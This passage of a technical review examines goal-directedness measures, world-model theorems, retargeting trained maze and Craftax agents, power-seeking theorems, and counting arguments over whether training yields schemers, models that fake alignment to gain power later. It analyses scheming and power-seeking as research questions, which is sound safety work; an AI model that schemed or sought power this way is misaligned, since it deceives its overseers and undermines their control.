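In a world of two rooms, where an agent can only stay or move to the other room, there are four deterministic policies, and choosing actions at random produces each with probability 1/4. If each room has a random reward, which the agent collects at every step that ends there, the optimal policy is always to go to the better room and stay. "Go to room 1" and "go to room 2" are each optimal half the time, so each has G = 0.5/0.25 = 2. "Always stay" and "always move" are never optimal, so their G is 0. With ten rooms, all directly connected, there are 10^10 policies, but only the ten of the form "go to room k" are ever optimal. Each is optimal with probability 1/10, so each has G = 0.1/10^-10 = 10^9.

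The scores change if the random rewards belong to actions instead of rooms, so that staying in room 1, leaving room 1, staying in room 2 and leaving room 2 each have their own reward, drawn uniformly from the same range:

| Policy | Rewards for rooms | Rewards for actions, discount factor near 1 | Rewards for actions, discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to room 1 | 2 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Go to room 2 | 2 | 1.42 | 1 |
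| Always move | 0 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a discount factor near 1, the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Moving back and forth is optimal if the average reward of the two moves exceeds the reward for staying in either room, which happens with probability 7/24. With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward matters, so the choices in the two rooms are independent. All four policies are then equally likely, and the measure does not distinguish between them.

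Listing every reward function is impossible in larger problems, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess how a given policy was sampled. In random environments where every state has an action that leaves the agent in place, the most useful feature was how often the policy stayed put, which optimal policies did less often than random ones.

In environments with less structure, where each action leads to a random mixture of states, the difference almost disappeared. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for such an environment, and the most common optimal policy came up at most three times. If the environment had ten states and four actions, like their main ones, it had about a million policies, and sampling them uniformly would give the same result. But 10,000 draws are too few to rule out a moderate imbalance, because the results would look much the same if half of the policies were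 never optimal.

The classifiers also failed a test on damaged policies. Xu and Rivera trained policies for a game in which a taxi delivers passengers, then changed 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals, so they had probably learned to detect some side effect of optimization.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure is objective, because each shows only how well a formal model fits a system. For example, a mouse that runs to cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese right now. Each description may fit equally well, so somebody has to choose between them. Some of their other examples are weaker. For instance, they object that random wandering in a grid without cheese is indistinguishable from the optimal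 pursuit of cheese, but they also note that MEG gives every policy a score of zero in that case.

The balloon that the triangle abandoned and the four scores for two rooms both support their main point. But a measure can depend on the observer's choices and still be informative. Once the observer has fixed the possible goals, the baseline and the environments, the score is a fact about the policy. The set of policies that count as goal-directed still depends on those choices.

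### Share of parameter space

Even if researchers agreed on which policies are goal-directed, the volume of that set would depend on how policies are counted. Xu and Rivera's random baseline counts every policy once, whereas random network weights produce some policies far more often than others.

Suppose a neural network with ten outputs controls an agent in the ten connected rooms. If output k means "go to room k", then heading for room 3 from every room is a constant function, which a network can implement with one large bias. Such simple functions are often common among random networks. If the rooms instead form a ring and output k means "go k rooms clockwise", heading for room 3 requires a different output in each room, and the constant functions are the policies that stay put or circle forever. The ten "go to room k" policies have a G of 10^9 under both conventions, but they may be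 common among random networks under the first and rare under the second.

Mice that always reached the cheese had high LLC estimates, so there may be less volume around their policies than around the simpler ones. But nobody has measured the total volume of goal-directed policies in a network of realistic size.

Researchers can count good policies more directly when the policies are small programs. Ma and Hermundstad did this in a 2022 bioRxiv preprint on foraging, where an animal repeatedly chooses between options whose chances of reward change over time. Their programs have at most five internal states, which serve as a memory of past observations. Only a small fraction of the possible programs were good, but that was still about a quarter of a million. These programs behaved in diverse ways, and single mutations, each a small change to a program's structure, linked them. So good policies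 can be rare but still varied and connected, and a search that changes one part of a program at a time can move between them without losing much performance.

These programs are a limited stand-in for network weights. Like Xu and Rivera's baseline, a count of programs ignores differences in volume. A mutation is a discrete jump, and the equivalent change to a network might involve thousands of weights, or there might be no low-loss path between the two networks. The programs also only had to do well at one kind of task, which is a weaker requirement than bringing about an outcome across many environments. The study makes it plausible that good policies form a connected set, but we can't infer from it how large that set is in a neural network.

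Policies with the same goal may also be scattered across parameter space. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode their goals directly.

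Redundancy offers a simpler explanation for the probes' failure. The weights fully determine what a network does, so they must contain the information the probes were looking for. In the policy σ(w1·w2), the settings (1, 2) and (−1, −2) favour action A, while (1, −2) and (−1, 2) favour action B. No straight line separates the two pairs, but the sign of w1·w2 does. A non-linear probe can learn to multiply two numbers, but undoing the redundancy of a larger network from 1,000 examples is much harder. The probes' failure therefore shows that the two sets of networks are hard to separate by their raw weights, but they may still differ sharply in what they do.

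### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

In 2022 John Wentworth posed the "agent-like structure problem" of when a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a small research team's attempt to state this precisely. The team's working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a model of the world that it updates from observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results.

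In the proposed argument, we run every policy in a large class for T steps in each of a varied set of environments, and discard the policies that perform badly. The question is whether the remaining policies have the three parts. The environments need to be varied because a simple rule can perform well across a narrow set. For example, following the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops.

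Look-up tables are a counterexample. For any successful policy, there is a table that lists the policy's action after every possible sequence of observations. The table performs just as well but has no model, planner or values. But with four possible observations and 20 steps, it needs over a trillion rows, and the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of steps. The essay therefore proposes an upper limit on the length of a policy's description. A network with a million 16-bit parameters takes at most 16 million bits to describe, plus its architecture, so it cannot store a trillion independent rows. If it matches the table's performance, it must use some regularity that makes the table compressible.

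The limit must not be too tight, or it would exclude everything that performs well, so the essay sets it no lower than the description length of an ideal agent. The hoped-for result is then a function f such that

agent structure ≥ f(description length, running time, gap from ideal performance)

A function f could take a network's parameter count, running time and performance, and return the minimum amount of agent structure the network must contain. Ideally, f would approach its maximum as the running time grows and the performance gap shrinks. The essay expresses the hope that such results could formalize informal arguments about the relative number of schemers, which are models that only pretend to share their trainers' goals.

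Nobody has defined "agent structure" mathematically, so this claim is not a theorem or even a conjecture. The function f = 0 satisfies the inequality but is uninformative, and according to the essay, there may be no better one. Some policies might perform perfectly in the long run without any agent structure.

A limit on description length also ignores computing time. A minimax player has a short description but may need millions of steps to choose a move, whereas many networks do a fixed amount of computation per action. A network with many parameters and little time may do better with a large collection of shortcuts than with a general planner. Simplicity bias cannot replace the limit either, because the functions that random networks compute most often are not always those with short programs, as the parity example showed.

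### What general agents must know

The strongest theorems so far concern one of the three parts, the world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an input and then acts. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. They assume that for every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, the chance that an action in one state leads to another, with

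|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.1) on goals with 101 steps (n = 101), its policy determines the probability of a transition that happens half the time to within about 0.075. With n = 1,001, the error is at most 0.024. Even if the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.071 when n = 1,001.

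In the proof, we infer probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and let it choose in advance between two ways to succeed: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If the true probability is 30%, a good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. Its choice switches when k is near 30, so we can infer that the probability is about 30%.

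The environment must have finitely many states and fixed rules, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the full state and act deterministically. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because the best policy for such goals need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as average performance was good.

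The theorem does not solve the agent structure problem, because it applies to a policy regardless of how the policy works internally. A table that lists a good action for every goal and history satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Anyone could work out the transition probabilities from the table's rows, but the table doesn't use them to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it.

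The theorem describes agents that others can direct to many different goals, so it also leaves open which goals an agent has of its own, if any. The mouse that always walks to the top-left corner fails at nearly every other goal, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it. On an open grid, this mouse needs no model beyond the rule "go up or left".

Later work relaxes several of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for a model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with good average performance. His proofs treat predictions as bets on whether an event will happen. If the event's probability differs from 50%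 by m, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, then its regret as a fraction of the best achievable success rate is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An agent with a regret of 2% can bet the wrong way only about 2% of the time on an event with a 90% chance, but about half the time on an event with a 51% chance. Good average performance therefore requires an agent to get the clear cases right but barely constrains its bets on the close ones.

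Nayebi also derives a limited result about internal structure. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite confident bets. An agent whose memory is identical after both must do badly on at least one, so a successful agent's memory must differ between them. If two agents both approach perfect performance and keep no distinctions that their bets don't require, their memories match up to relabelling on the histories tested. This is the closest any of these results comes to showing that capable agents share a structure. But trained networks have no obvious reason to drop every distinction they don't need, and two systems whose memories match up to relabelling can still compute the same thing in very different ways.

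Nayebi stresses that the task also has to test a distinction before it can force an agent to make it. So good performance on levels with the cheese in the corner doesn't show whether a mouse's network represents cheese, the corner or both.

Researchers can also look for such representations directly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes presented as text. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether such an agent lacks the goal or the ability. They therefore used non-linear probes on the model's activations and recovered a coarse map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with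 this map, so some of its apparent errors may have been reasonable moves based on an inaccurate map.

When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. This behaviour could come from a second goal, a habit learned from text about keys and doors, or a misreading of the instructions.

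## Changing what a trained policy aims at

Two networks that compute the same function respond identically to every input, so they are equally easy to redirect by changing their inputs. They may not be equally easy to redirect by changing their parameters or activations, as the two-parameter policy σ(w1·w2) shows.

### Equal policies that respond differently

The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1, so both pick action A about 73% of the time. A gradient step of size η that raises the product adds η·w2 to w1 and η·w1 to w2. The product then rises by about

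η × (w1² + w2²)

This is 2η at (1, 1) and about 100η at (10, 0.1), or 50 times as much. With η = 0.01, the first network's preference for A rises from 73.1% to 73.5%, and the second's rises from 73.1% to 88.1%. A step of 0.02 in the opposite direction instead lowers the first network's preference to 72.3% and the second's to 26.9%, so the second network now prefers B.

The factor of 50 is roughly 7 × 7. The gradient is about seven times as long at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so the same step size moves the weights seven times as far, and each unit of movement has seven times the effect. With Adam the ratio would be only about 5, because its first step changes every weight by about the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. Regardless of the optimizer, the shortest distance the weights can move to turn a 73% preference for A into a 73% preference for B is about 1.73 from (1, 1) and about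 0.2 from (10, 0.1).

The network at (10, 0.1) is easier to redirect by training than the one at (1, 1), but it can be harder to redirect by editing activations. Suppose the first weight produces a hidden value of w1, which is then multiplied by w2. Subtracting 1 from the hidden value makes the network at (1, 1) pick A 50% of the time, but the one at (10, 0.1) still picks A 71% of the time.

The sum w1² + w2² is smallest where the two weights are equal in size and grows without limit along the fibre. Gradient training in small steps keeps w1² − w2² constant, so the starting weights largely determine how responsive the trained network will be. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pulls the network towards the balanced and least responsive settings. More responsive settings are also more sensitive to random noise in the weights, which disturbs the product seven times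 as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1).

Larger networks with ReLU units can also have different weights but behave identically, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Even a complete record of a network's behaviour is therefore not enough to work out how much fine-tuning it would take to change what the network aims at.

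### Editing the target inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to redirect one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained to reach cheese that was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

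In about 5,000 test mazes where the two routes diverge, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. If the agent planned the shortest route, only the number of steps would matter, so the cheese seems to attract it partly by being close in the image.

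The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 in which the positive activations follow the position of the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced the activations in them with those from a different maze. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else that affects behaviour.

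The team then removed the cheese and raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at the position in one channel that corresponds to a chosen square. The agent often headed for that square. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path to the square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

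These scores are averages per step, not shares of successful runs. If every step of a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the path without a detour about once in 6,000 attempts, and at 0.695 about once in 1,400. The agent would reach its target more often than this, because it can pause or wander and still arrive, and because the averages mix easy squares with hard ones. The agent was easiest to steer to squares near its usual route to the top-right corner. Part of the average score therefore reflects its original tendency to go to that corner, although the edits raised the score at every distance from the route.

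Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues also recorded the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden, but adding the difference had no effect. The subtraction also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

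The edits seem to change where the cheese appears to be, much as changing the image would. Nobody used them to make the agent pursue anything other than cheese or the corner, and the agent may have no mechanism for doing so.

### A few weights in a Craftax agent

A later preliminary study looked for a more general mechanism in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps with rewards for a long series of achievements, such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters.

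If the agent's activations contained a record of its current goal, editing that record might redirect the agent. The investigator trained linear probes to predict from the activations what the agent would next achieve, gather, craft or interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation, because the situation often makes the next useful action obvious. Editing the activations along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals. The agent might still represent its goals in a non-linear form, or have goals that the investigator did not test for.

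Changing the weights worked better. The investigator fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps each, rewarding each copy for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights. The investigator then transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copy on the new reward.

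Many of the selected weights were the same across separate fine-tuning runs on the same reward, and across runs on rewards that call for similar skills, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. An agent given transplanted weights for two rewards at once usually pursued both.

This is good evidence that a small share of the weights can determine which rewards the agent pursues. But finding a change to few weights can still take considerable training, since each search took a twentieth as many steps as the original training. The penalty also pushed fine-tuning towards small changes. Most of the new tasks were already useful in the ordinary game, so the transplants may only have strengthened existing habits. The investigator favours this reading and describes the results as partly retargetable reflexes, with no sign of a long-range planner that could be given any goal.

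### Searching among behaviours instead of weights

An edit that redirects one network will generally fail on another that behaves identically but has its units in a different order. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, avoid this problem by describing a policy by the states it visits and the actions it takes there. Their starting point is the policy's occupancy measure,

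d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ_t γ^t × P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

where t counts steps from zero. This is the share of time the policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted by γ. For example, take a world of two rooms, a start in room 1 and γ = 0.9. The policy "always stay" spends 100% of its discounted time staying in room 1, while "always move" spends 53% leaving room 1 and 47% leaving room 2. The weights don't appear in the formula, so all networks with the same policy have the same occupancy measure.

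Li and colleagues turn this description into something they can search:

1. They run many policies and record the states and actions.
2. An encoder network condenses an unordered sample of these state-action pairs into a short list of numbers, the policy's code.
3. A decoder network receives a code and a state and learns to act as the original policy would. Other small networks predict the policy's return under each of several rewards.
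4. An extra training term arranges the codes so that policies with similar returns are close together.
5. To produce a new behaviour, they adjust a code by gradient descent until its predicted returns meet a request, and then let the decoder act on it.

One test of the method used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with one reward for speed and another for saving energy. In one task, the search started from a fast, wasteful policy with a speed return of about 8,000 and an energy return of about −4,000. The target was a speed return of 6,000 and an energy return of at least −3,000. Over 100 tasks of this kind, the search found a suitable code 98 times, according to the model's predictions. When run, the resulting policies had speed returns that differed from the targets by 11.67% on average. A version without the extra term that arranges codes by return succeeded in only 11 of the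 100 tasks.

Besides removing the redundancy, the description leaves out states that a policy never visits. If the data came only from levels with the cheese in the corner, the cheese-seeking and corner-seeking mice could have identical codes. The search is also reliable only near behaviours in the training data. Li and colleagues restrict each step to directions in which the codes of similar training policies vary. Without this restriction, the predicted returns drifted away from the real ones.

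Only the decoder can be steered, and the original policies are no easier to redirect than before. The decoder learned from agents trained on many different weightings of speed against energy.

### A theorem about retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem concerns an earlier stage, the procedure that turns a setting θ into an outcome. The setting may be a list of goals or the reward weights used in training. The simple definition of retargetability requires only one rearrangement of θ, while the full theorem uses several and counts the results.

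Let p(A | θ) and p(B | θ) be the probabilities that the outcome falls in one set of outcomes, A, or in another, B. The orbit of θ is the set of all settings we can make by rearranging its entries. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every orbit, we can choose n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

- Each one turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into a setting that favours B.
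- The new settings are always allowed.
- No two of the rearrangements ever produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

By the theorem, every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. To prove it, suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. Each of the n rearrangements is reversible, so it turns these into k different settings that favour B. The third condition keeps the resulting n groups from overlapping, so at least n × k settings in the orbit favour B.

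In the Pac-Man example, A contains only the ghost and B contains the cherry and the apple. Suppose Pac-Man assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in some order and always goes for the highest. The table lists the values in the order ghost, cherry, apple:

| Favours the ghost | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
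| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

Two of the six settings lead to the ghost and four lead to fruit, so n = 2. With 1,000 kinds of fruit, n would be 1,000. Pac-Man can reach the fruit only by staying alive. Staying alive keeps more outcomes available, which is roughly what Turner and Tadepalli mean by seeking power.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is hard to explore. If the only reward is for being in the starting state, any reasonable algorithm will train an agent to stay put. Moving that reward to the end of the game should produce an agent that finishes it, but only if the algorithm explores well enough to discover the ending. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never left the first room, so rearranging the rewards could not make it produce an agent that does. They speculate that better training algorithms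 will generally be more retargetable.

Retargetability in this sense is different from being easy to redirect with a small change. If θ is the weights of σ(w1·w2), the only rearrangement swaps them, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy is therefore not retargetable in its weights, although moving them by 0.2 from (10, 0.1) reverses its preference. A retargetable policy may also need a large change to redirect it, because a rearrangement can move θ arbitrarily far.

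The theorem counts settings but doesn't give the probability that designers or training will select each one. Suppose they select each of the two ghost-favouring settings with probability 45% and each of the other four with probability 2.5%. Pac-Man then goes to the ghost 90% of the time, even though twice as many settings lead to fruit. We need a further assumption to get a forecast from the theorem, such as that all the settings in an orbit are equally likely.

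### Objections from Turner and Thorstad

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) criticizes his own earlier results, listing this theorem and a previous one about optimal policies as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments". He writes that he misdirected thousands of hours into theorems about power-seeking because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximize reward. He argues that in the most widely used methods, the reward controls how strongly each update changes the network, and nothing guarantees that the network will come to pursue reward. If so, we can learn little about trained agents' goals by counting reward functions. Turner thinks a sound counting argument about what training produces would have to compare volumes of parameter space, which is much harder than counting functions.

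The philosopher David Thorstad questions what follows from the proofs, though he does not dispute the proofs themselves. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that the results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the worry about AI is that it will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too.

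Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. If most rearrangements of a good reward function are bad, designers need some judgment, but it doesn't follow that they will choose badly. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) goes further, arguing that none of the leading defences of the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking establishes a version strong enough to support the worry.

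The best reply is that designers choose the reward but not the goal that the network learns. The agent that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal from a sensible reward. On this view, θ should stand for the learned goal. A reader makes a related point against Turner in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. If an AI would be misaligned even when training worked as intended, the reader argues, imperfections in training are unlikely to make it aligned.

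The reply answers the objection that good designers would avoid the problem, but the theorem still isn't a forecast. It gives every rearrangement of the intended goal the same weight, whereas training makes some wrong goals far more likely than others. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, sought out the colours and shapes that had gone with reward, in proportions that a simple model could predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals and finds some truth in it, but thinks it may predict little.

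### Does steerability require varied targets?

If the target varies during training and the agent can see it, a policy that ignores it loses reward. For example, if the cheese is equally likely to be in any of the four corners and the mouse has time to visit only one, a mouse that ignores the cheese succeeds 25% of the time. If the target never varies, ignoring it loses no reward, although the architecture or earlier training may still make the agent respond to it.

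The maze agents provide a rough test of this. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed in how much the cheese's position varied, from a single corner square to a 15 × 15 region. Mini and colleagues report that the two networks with the smallest regions, 1 × 1 and 2 × 2, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The others did, at least some of the time. A little variation in the cheese's position may therefore be enough to make a network pursue it more widely, since a 3 × 3 region has at most nine possible positions. But there was only one network for each region size, and the threshold might differ in another set of runs.

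Varied targets should also make a network easier to steer through its activations. If a network gets the target's position from its input, its intermediate layers have to carry that information, and editing the activations there can change it. This happened in the maze network, but several parts of the network carried the position, so when only some were edited, the others counteracted the edit.

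The Craftax agent had many different tasks, but it was never told which one to pursue. Its observations and inventory usually determined what to do next, so it didn't need a separate record of its goal, which may be why the probes found none. Task variety probably matters for activation steering mainly when the same situation calls for different actions depending on the target. HalfCheetah's decoder was trained this way, since the right action in a given state depended on the code.

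Steering through the weights depends less on varied targets. The policy at (10, 0.1) is highly responsive simply because its weights are unbalanced. Brown and Young's two-stage agents show that fine-tuning can also give a competent agent a new goal even if it has pursued only one before, although their second stage was as long as the first.

Varied training could still make such changes easier by building skills that many goals share. To test this, researchers could train one group of networks with a fixed target and another with a varied one, and measure the smallest weight change that redirects each network without making it less competent. They would have to account for the scale of the weights, which alone changed the effect of a gradient step by a factor of 50 in the two-parameter policy.

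## Counting arguments about the goals training produces

Turner gave up on counting reward functions to forecast what training produces. A similar counting argument is still popular, about schemers, which are models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Researchers disagree about whether it should count goals, functions or parameter settings.

### The strict and the hazy argument

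Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes four kinds of model that would earn high reward. Suppose the reward is for collecting gold coins during a training episode.

- A training saint wants what the developers reward, which is gold coins.
- A model with a misgeneralized goal wants something that nearly always goes with gold coins in training, such as round gold objects.
- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
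- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time. It understands that it is in training, and it collects coins because it expects good performance to bring power later, for itself or for other AIs.

The first three kinds of model need fairly specific goals. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, since a model that wanted to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all time would have a reason to collect coins now. So among models that earn high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, training should select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

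Carlsmith doesn't accept the argument's last step as it stands. The step assumes that SGD is equally likely to pick each individual model, but training may favour one whole class of models over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants of each kind is a poor guide to where he ate.

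Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer that gets high reward, so we should take scheming seriously unless we have some further reason to think that training avoids it. This argument still depends on how many different goals could lead to scheming. A model could also play along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith sees no need to worry about that because it requires one very specific goal. He admits that the argument is unprincipled. After weighing many other considerations, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, somewhat better than human, aware of its situation and trained by standard methods.

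Both versions assume that scheming is a good strategy, but a schemer's goal might drift during training anyway. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack better. He might end up caring about bricks. Reward also doesn't favour one long-term goal over another once a model schemes, because its behaviour in training no longer depends on which one it has. All these goals belong to one fibre of the training return, and reward doesn't keep the model at any particular point on it. A model that foresees this has less reason to scheme to protect its goal.

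Training might overcome even a huge numerical advantage for schemers. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, and that each gradient step can halve the remaining possibilities. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. But those steps must favour non-schemers, and selection by reward doesn't change the ratio if both kinds of model earn exactly the same reward. Carlsmith hopes that schemers' extra reasoning makes them perform worse. For a Bayesian learner, a tiny difference would be enough. If schemers' loss were higher by just 0.0001 per example, they would lose a 2^100 advantage after about 693,000 examples.

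### A parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) show in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same form of argument can lead to a false conclusion. A network must implement a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, but a network that overfits (fits the training data but fails elsewhere) can do almost anything on them. So there are more networks that overfit than networks that generalize. Other things being equal, training should therefore produce one that overfits, but in practice it usually doesn't.

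Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Training on 992 problems fixes 992 of the answers, and the number of functions that remain is only 4,267 digits shorter.

A function drawn uniformly from those that remain would get each new problem right with probability 1/19,999, so it would solve about 5,000 of the other 100 million. Only about one function in 10^(185 million) would solve more than half of them. Yet networks trained on these 992 problems generalize to new ones.

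An ordinary network can compute only a minute share of these functions. One with a million 16-bit parameters has at most 2^16,000,000 settings, about 10^(4.8 million), so it can compute at most that many functions. But this limit doesn't explain why networks generalize, because they can still compute plenty of bad solutions. Belrose and Pope note that poisoned networks, like the one described earlier, usually lie quite close to the networks that SGD finds, and that wider networks can represent more functions but usually generalize better, the opposite of what one would expect from the count.

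Belrose and Pope parody the hazy argument in the same way, arguing that overfitting should have seemed a serious possibility because there are lots of ways to overfit. In the comments on their essay, Carlsmith replied that overfitting was a serious possibility before anybody had evidence. If Bob goes golfing in a town with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not much about where he will have dinner. Likewise, the fact that networks generalize is evidence against schemers only if whatever steers training away from overfitting also steers it away from scheming.

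Unlike a network that overfits, a schemer would get held-out examples right, because it wants to look good. One reader of the essay cites Langosco and colleagues' agent, which ran past the coin much less often when the researchers moved the coin in 2% of levels. Many strange goals would have fitted those levels too, but the agent mostly learned the intended one. Another reader answers that this agent was far too simple to scheme, and that a system capable of scheming could do well on every level whatever its goal. The parody therefore refutes a uniform count over functions, but we can't infer from good test scores how often training produces schemers.

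### Indifference and the goal slot

Belrose and Pope trace both bad arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible result the same probability unless we have a reason to favour one. It works for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. But it fails for the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never stop balanced on a corner.

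The principle also gives contradictory answers. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. This probability is undefined until we specify how the chord is drawn. It is 1/3 if we pick both endpoints uniformly on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick a point uniformly along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle.

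Carlsmith's four kinds of model raise the same problem. If each kind is equally likely, the probability of a schemer is 25%, but if each goal is equally likely, it is close to 100%. (His own estimate of 25% does not come from this division.)

In the comments, a reader objects that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless someone deliberately built them in. The author replies that perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet legs evolved easily. *Counting arguments in AI safety* still treats counting as weak evidence, which seems right when we know nothing about the selection process, but we do know something about training.

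The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying indifference only to the most basic variables, those that explain the others. This restriction could rescue the counting argument if an AI had a "goal slot" whose contents directed an all-purpose engine for achieving goals. The goal would then explain the behaviour, so we could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between functions, and the parody would no longer apply.

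Belrose and Pope reject both Huemer's rule and the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal. They argue that an engine able to serve any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to carry knowledge and skills that its present goal never needs. They expect training to produce specialized habits instead, each triggered by its own context. On this view, a goal is only a convenient description of the resulting behaviour.

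They add that we may not learn much about what a system does even from an explicit internal objective. For example, a hospital planner might ask a language model for N operation plans and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Raising N would turn up plans that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room without ever operating, but it would not make the planner blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

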